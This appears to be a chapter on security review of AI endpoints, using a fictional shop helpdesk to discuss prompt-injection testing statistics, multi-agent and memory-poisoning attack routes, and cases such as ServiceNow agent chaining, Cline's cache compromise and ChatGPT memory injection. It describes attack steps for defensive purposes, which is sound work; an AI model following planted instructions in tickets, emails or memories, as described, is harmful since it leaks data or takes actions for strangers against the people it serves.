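It takes 299 trials with no successful attack to show that the success rate is below 1%, or 473 trials if the test allows for one success. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A person could make 100 attempts on a public chatbot in an afternoon, and a program could make them in a few minutes.

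At four cents a call, as in the earlier cost example, 299 single-call trials cost about $12. Making the trials different enough from one another for the formula to apply is harder than paying for them.

TicketOracle's ten trials per attack shared one conversation, so in the worst case, ten trials in which the attack failed provide only as much evidence as one, and the attack's success rate could still be as high as 95%. A tester can avoid much of this problem by starting a new conversation for each trial, with a different test customer and different help articles.

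A tester who sends the same text in every fresh conversation learns almost nothing about how the endpoint will handle other text an attacker might write. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of attacks on compliance documents that models generate, compared several kinds of injected text. With Claude Sonnet 5, attempts to override the model's instructions never succeeded, but the average success rate across all kinds of attack was 10.7%. With GPT-4o, 30% of the override attempts succeeded, as did every attempt to make it falsify information. A tester who tried only overrides would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable both models were.

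Real attackers also change their text after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. This is a good reason to doubt the lower scores that Nagaraja and Bahsi give to designs with prompt guardrails.

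A public competition gives a better idea of what persistent attackers can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so there was no sign that people were running out of ideas. At a rate of 0.5%, 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

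The competition was easier than Eve's attack in some ways, because participants could read the whole conversation before planting their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Other rules made it harder. The model had only one turn in which to go wrong, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the model's final answer also hid what had happened. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, not as a forecast of real attacks. That seems right given what attackers were allowed to know, but an attacker who wanted only the token and didn't care about hiding the theft could do better than their scoring suggests.

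Models have improved since then. The competition has returned several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The paper then investigates whether the problem was solved.

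A team at Google DeepMind wrote 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools for a user and reads one result that an attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the model then calls an unrelated tool with the right details. Groups of AI agents, rather than people, searched for text that would work, sharing notes and copying from each other's best attempts. Every target did worse against more capable attacking models. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 100% of scenarios against one attacker but in only 87% against another.

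These two figures show how the formula can mislead. A tester who had used only the weaker attacker would have seen no successful attacks in 100 scenarios and concluded, with 95% confidence, that the success rate was at most 3%. That bound would have applied only to the weaker attacker. The stronger one succeeded in 13% of scenarios.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions as targets to measure whether a model follows a stranger's instructions at all. Some models might follow those instructions but refuse harmful ones, so the success rate for stealing tokens could be lower. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models. But attackers will keep getting better, and a shop that tests its chatbot in December can't try attacks invented the following March.

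For endpoint A, it makes sense to run the stub tests first and fix any flaws they reveal. Attacking the real model before then would only measure how often customers could exploit a flaw that must be fixed anyway. After the repair, the tester can concentrate on planted help articles, false statements about resets and leaks of the system prompt. The tester should revise the attacks after each failure, or have a strong model do it. If no attack succeeds, the tester should report the effort made, such as "two days and 600 varied attempts without success", rather than call the endpoint "resistant to prompt injection".

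### Recording findings and refusing a release

As well as the usual details of the attack and the harm, a finding about an AI endpoint has to let somebody repeat the test after the model, prompt or tools have changed. The finding for A's main flaw could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | A, with Gemini 3.5 Flash; version numbers of the code and system prompt |
| Writer and capability | (customer, reset another customer's token) |
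| Route | Chat message, model, reset request, account API |
| Evidence | Stub test failed on the first run; real model not tested |
| Harm | The customer can use another service as someone else; the shop can't undo what happens there |
| Missing control | The API doesn't check who is asking |
| Fix and owner | Send the customer's own credential in the header; accounts team |
| Test that closes it | The same stub reply leaves Bob's token unchanged, and Eve can still reset her own |

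The last row includes a legitimate reset because developers could pass the first half of the test by breaking the tool for everyone.

If the evidence comes from attacks on the real model, the finding should also give the number of attempts and successes, how each was defined, whether every attempt began a new conversation, and whether the attacker could revise the text. The definition of an attempt can greatly change the success rate. In the competition, participants tried an attack as often as they liked and then chose which results to submit for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The tester should keep the working attack text for retests but limit who can read it.

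The shop should refuse to release an endpoint if a stub test shows that a writer could harm somebody else or cause harm the shop can't undo, and no other tested control would prevent it. A low success rate against the real model shouldn't justify an exception, because safety would then depend on how often strangers try and how skilled they are. The shop should also refuse an endpoint if nobody can say whose text reaches the model or what its credentials allow, because the reviewer then can't tell which tests to run.

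Ordinary code can't rule out harm that comes only from what the chatbot says, so this kind of harm needs a different decision. A wrong delivery estimate is a nuisance, and the owner can reasonably agree in writing to accept a small rate of them. Wrong advice about what to do after a token theft is more serious, so the shop could have the chatbot show a fixed page instead of generating an answer.

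A shouldn't be available to customers as it stands. The shop can remove the reset tool today, let A keep answering questions from public help articles, and restore the tool when the API passes the stub tests.

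## Attack paths that cross endpoints, and the case against separate review

The stub tests cover one endpoint at a time. A product can pass all of them and still be unsafe, because one endpoint's output can become another's input.

In the helpdesk, a reviewer who looked only at endpoint C, the staff assistant, would list support staff as its writers and find no excess authority, because C can do nothing that those staff may not do themselves. Endpoint B, the email summariser, has no tools, and once the ticket page encodes its notes, a malicious summary only appears as odd text on that page. But C reads B's notes, so a stranger's email can reach a model that can issue refunds.

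The register lists email senders among C's writers only because somebody traced the notes back by hand. A company with 50 endpoints has 1,225 pairs, so it needs a procedure for tracing data between them.

### Tracing writers through the whole product

The procedure treats stores, such as ticket notes or saved memories, in the same way as endpoints:

1. List every AI endpoint and every store that one of them reads or writes.
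2. For each item v, record D(v), the people who can put text there directly.
3. For each item, record R(v), the other items that its text comes from.
4. Give each item the writers of everything in its R(v).
5. Repeat step 4 until a full pass adds nobody.
6. Recompute each endpoint's excess authority with the longer lists.

In symbols, W₀(v) = D(v), and each pass computes

Wₖ₊₁(v) = Wₖ(v) ∪ ⋃ Wₖ(u), taken over all u in R(v).

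In the helpdesk, text from B goes into the ticket notes, C reads those notes, and A reads the help articles. The table leaves out chat histories and system prompts for brevity.

| Item | Direct writers | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help articles | Article authors | No change | No change |
| Ticket notes | Support staff | Support staff, email senders | No change |
| A: customer chatbot | Customers | Customers, article authors | No change |
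| B: email summariser | Email senders | No change | No change |
| C: staff assistant | Support staff | No change | Support staff, email senders |

The procedure stops after the third pass, which adds nobody. A has gained the pairs that let an article author reset customers' tokens. B still has only one pair, (email sender, write the text of a ticket note). C's list was empty and now contains (email sender, read any ticket note) and (email sender, refund any order).

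The lists only grow and the number of writers is finite, so the procedure always stops, even if two endpoints feed each other. With m items, at most m − 1 passes can add a writer to any list, because the shortest route between two items has at most m − 1 steps.

Suppose the shop now uses C to draft help articles from solved tickets. Email senders reach the notes in the first pass, C in the second, the articles in the third and A in the fourth. If A still uses its shared service account, a stranger's email could now cause a customer's token to be reset, even though nobody has edited A. The shop should therefore rerun the procedure whenever a connection changes, which a short program can do from the register.

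This worst-case result assumes that any text can pass through every step. A reviewer can remove a connection if ordinary code prevents instructions from passing. For example, if B could return only one of five fixed categories and code rejected anything else, a stranger could get an email filed wrongly but couldn't send C a message. A connection that carries a free-text summary can't be removed this way, because the summary can repeat an instruction.

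### Attacks that passed between real components

In a separate test of ServiceNow, AppOmni's Aaron Costello used an account that could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. An administrator had two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and summarises tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. The attack took four steps:

1. From the weak account, Costello created a ticket with an instruction hidden in its description.
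2. The administrator used the summarising agent on that ticket.
3. The agent couldn't carry out the instruction alone, so ServiceNow's software found the more powerful agent and passed it the task.
4. That agent copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Because an administrator had started the conversation, the agents ran with that administrator's permissions. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to email records outside the company.

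By default, ServiceNow puts agents that share a chat channel into one team and lets them find each other. Every agent in a team can pass text to every other, so anyone who can write to one agent can get text to all of them. A team of ten has 90 of these one-way connections. Costello recommends smaller teams, each limited to the agents needed for one task, and human approval for powerful tools.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello had set up the agents, so the test shows that a route exists through a real product, not that criminals have used it. It also shows that a reviewer should trace where output goes. The reviewer can then work backwards from the people who can read each store, which would have revealed that the attacker could read the copied ticket.

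Somebody did exploit a similar weakness at Cline, which makes an open-source programming assistant. In December 2025, Cline added an AI workflow to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the model could run shell commands, but the workflow had few GitHub permissions and no access to the keys for publishing releases. According to Willison (2026), the bug-sorting workflow shared a cache of software packages with the nightly release workflow, which did have those keys. An attacker who controlled the bug-sorting workflow could plant files in the cache for the release workflow to run.

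Khan's *Clinejection* dates the vulnerability from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. On 17 February, somebody used a still-valid publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* page. That version installed another program, OpenClaw, without users' consent, though Cline says OpenClaw wasn't malicious. A reviewer looking only at the bug-sorting workflow could easily have concluded that its limited permissions were enough protection. The list of stores therefore has to include caches and build files, even when the component that reads them uses no AI.

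Isolating a model doesn't protect a more powerful model that reads its answers. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports that ChatGPT gave web browsing to a second model with no access to the user's memories. Tenable's researchers planted a blog comment that made the browsing model end its answer with an instruction. ChatGPT then read the instruction as part of its own conversation and followed it. The researchers also used this route to make ChatGPT save a new memory, so the attack continued in later conversations.

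### Text that acts in a later session

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares such attacks to stored cross-site scripting, where a website saves a malicious script and a later visitor's browser runs it. The attacker doesn't have to be present when the text takes effect or know what the later user will ask.

Researchers tested whether a malicious request in one session could affect a later one, using 486 cases and an agent with memory, files and business tools. After the agent received the malicious request, they ended the session, kept only what the agent had stored, and made a harmless request in a new session. On average, the agent stored the planted text 77% of the time. A later session loaded it in 86% of those cases, and it changed the outcome in 65% of the cases where it was loaded. Overall, 42% of attacks succeeded. Attacks that planted false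 facts succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 36% for attempts to redirect the agent's actions and 7% for attempts to change its preferences.

A test that covers only the session with the malicious text can miss most of the danger. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted text once, in a tool result, and followed an agent through its later tasks. It compared five memory systems, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, either in the first session or in at least one later session. "Optimised" means that another model had improved the text for that memory system.

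| Memory system | First session, optimised text | Later sessions, ordinary text | Later sessions, optimised text | Later sessions, after about 50 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 26% | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 25% | 39% | 67% | 45% |

With Graphiti, the optimised text worked immediately in 4% of runs and later in 30%. The last column comes from runs that mixed four kinds of work, so the harmless conversations may not explain the whole difference. The result is still a good reason to test with a realistic history instead of an empty memory.

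The results also give reason to doubt that B's summaries would filter out planted text. Four of the systems kept at least part of it in over 95% of these single-domain runs. Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts, did so in 61% of runs with ordinary text and 77% with optimised text. Neither study tested the strongest current models, which may resist better. But *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that planted content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save false memories, and that defences written into the prompt worked inconsistently.

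A reviewer should also check whether a product loads its memories automatically. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that Hermes, which puts its saved memory into the system prompt of every session, was easier to poison than OpenClaw. The paper concludes that agents become easier to poison in proportion to how freely they use memory, but two agents are too few to establish that.

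A shared document index carries the same risk from one user to another. *DenialRAG* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single poisoned document produced a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. In Google's Gemini Enterprise, an outsider could hide instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email, and they took effect when an employee later ran a search. Google has fixed the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

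Ordinary businesses already try to plant memories in users' AI assistants. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that instructed a user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft reports that the prompts' success varied by assistant and over time, so the count measures attempts rather than harm.

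For stores that keep text, D(v) has to include everyone whose text is still there. For example, help articles written by an employee who left last year still reach A, even though that employee can no longer add new ones.

### The dispute over separate review

Some practitioners see AI endpoints as ordinary APIs and would extend existing reviews to cover them. Microsoft's training unit *Implement application security best practices for AI enabled applications* takes this position and recommends adding tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks and data extraction to a company's normal security testing. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo interprets the attack on Lilli the same way, because the reported flaws were missing authentication, SQL injection and a missing check on whose records a user could open. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which makes software for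 testing AI applications, so this interpretation doesn't obviously serve the company's interests.

Smith (2026), whose employer sells API security, goes further in *You Can't Secure AI Without Securing APIs* and argues that all ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list have "an API dimension". That is true but proves little, because applications nearly always call models through APIs. Smith even includes misinformation, on the grounds that APIs distribute it, but an API check could do little about a chatbot that gives a wrong delivery date.

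The fixes are better evidence for this position. A permission check in ordinary code protects Bob's token whatever the model generates, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that the model usually doesn't create the underlying flaw. But ordinary review only helps if it is done well. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed Lilli's flaw for more than two years. If so, adding AI endpoints to the same review would not have helped much.

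Others think reviewing AI endpoints requires its own methods and skills. Prompt injection has no complete fix, results vary between models, and planted text can take effect months later, so even an experienced web tester could wrongly pass an unsafe endpoint. Shostack's PHANTOM-B exists partly because older threat lists don't draw attention to some of these failures.

Lilli's writable prompts are weaker support. Rajat Rai, the security director quoted by The Stack, called the entry flaws "classic AppSec failures" but said traditional frameworks have no category for an attacker who silently changes how the system answers. D'Angelo treats the prompts as configuration, which companies already know how to protect. That seems right about who should be able to edit a prompt, but testing what an edit does is harder, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading the new wording.

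A third group would review the whole system together. Nagaraja and Bahsi found that in their healthcare design, conventional, model and prompt-based attacks often merged into a few routes through shared components. That design was never built, so the ServiceNow test and the Cline incident are better evidence. In both, the danger came from a connection between components with different powers.

### What separate review costs

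None of these works measures staff time, so the following is a rough estimate. Microsoft suggests at least two hours for a threat modelling session. If four people spend two hours on each endpoint, a company with 50 endpoints needs 400 person-hours, or ten working weeks for one person, before any testing.

Much of that work would be repeated. If all 50 endpoints call the model through one shared function, 50 teams could report the same flaw in it, and someone would have to merge the reports. If half of each session concerned shared parts, the company could review those parts once, in a two-hour session, and spend one hour on each endpoint, which would reduce the total to 208 person-hours. The teams would still have to check how each endpoint uses a shared part, because a refund tool that is safe when only staff can write to the model may be unsafe when strangers can.

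Much of the disagreement disappears if the team keeps a separate register entry for each endpoint but analyzes the system as a whole. The team then reviews shared components once, traces writers across the whole product, and gives extra time to the endpoints with the worst pairs.

People still disagree about whether companies should train their existing testers or hire specialists, and there is little evidence about which finds more flaws for the money. They also disagree about who should be able to stop a release. When the shop adds B, the new danger appears at C, so a reviewer who may block only the endpoint under review might have to approve B. The reviewer should be able to hold B back until C's refunds are safe, even if that delays a team whose own code has no flaw.

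### Monitoring after release

A review can't test attacks that nobody has invented yet, or text that a stranger will plant next month. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, therefore argue that companies should expect some attacks to succeed and should monitor the whole application. They list 14 kinds of threat and suggest records for detecting them, including:

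- which documents the application retrieved, where they came from and when they last changed
- tool results with unexpected fields, data types or lengths
- cases where one step's output becomes another step's input
- a document that keeps appearing in unrelated users' searches

The paper presents an argument and doesn't test how often such alerts would be right. Some would work badly for the helpdesk. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging retrieved text that contains commands, but customers' emails often contain commands, such as "please refund my order".

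False alarms can make an alert useless. If C handles 2,000 conversations a day and an alert wrongly flags 1% of them, staff would get about 600 false alarms a month and might have to find a single real attack among them.

The shop can write narrower rules from what it knows about C. Ordinary code can compare each refund with the order on the ticket the staff member opened, and hold the payment if they differ. AppOmni recommends comparing an agent's original task with the tools it used, so the shop could also review any refund in a conversation that began with a request for a summary. Neither rule would catch an attacker who wanted a refund on the ticket's own order, so C still needs the confirmation screen.

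To investigate a bad refund, the shop has to connect it to the conversation, the ticket note and the email behind it, which it can't do now because B logs only errors. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) recommends labels that stay with stored text, since the text may be read and cause harm long after it was written. Labeling each of B's notes "outside email" would help investigators, and ordinary code could also use the label to require approval for any refund after C had read such a note. The shop should keep these labels for as long as it keeps the text, because a ticket note may outlast C's logs, which are kept for a year.

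Deleting the original text may not end an attack, because copies can remain. In MemoryDojo's runs with A-MEM and optimised text, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one copy made after the first session. If a malicious email gets through, the shop should switch off C's refund tool until somebody has found and removed every note, saved memory and draft article that came from it.
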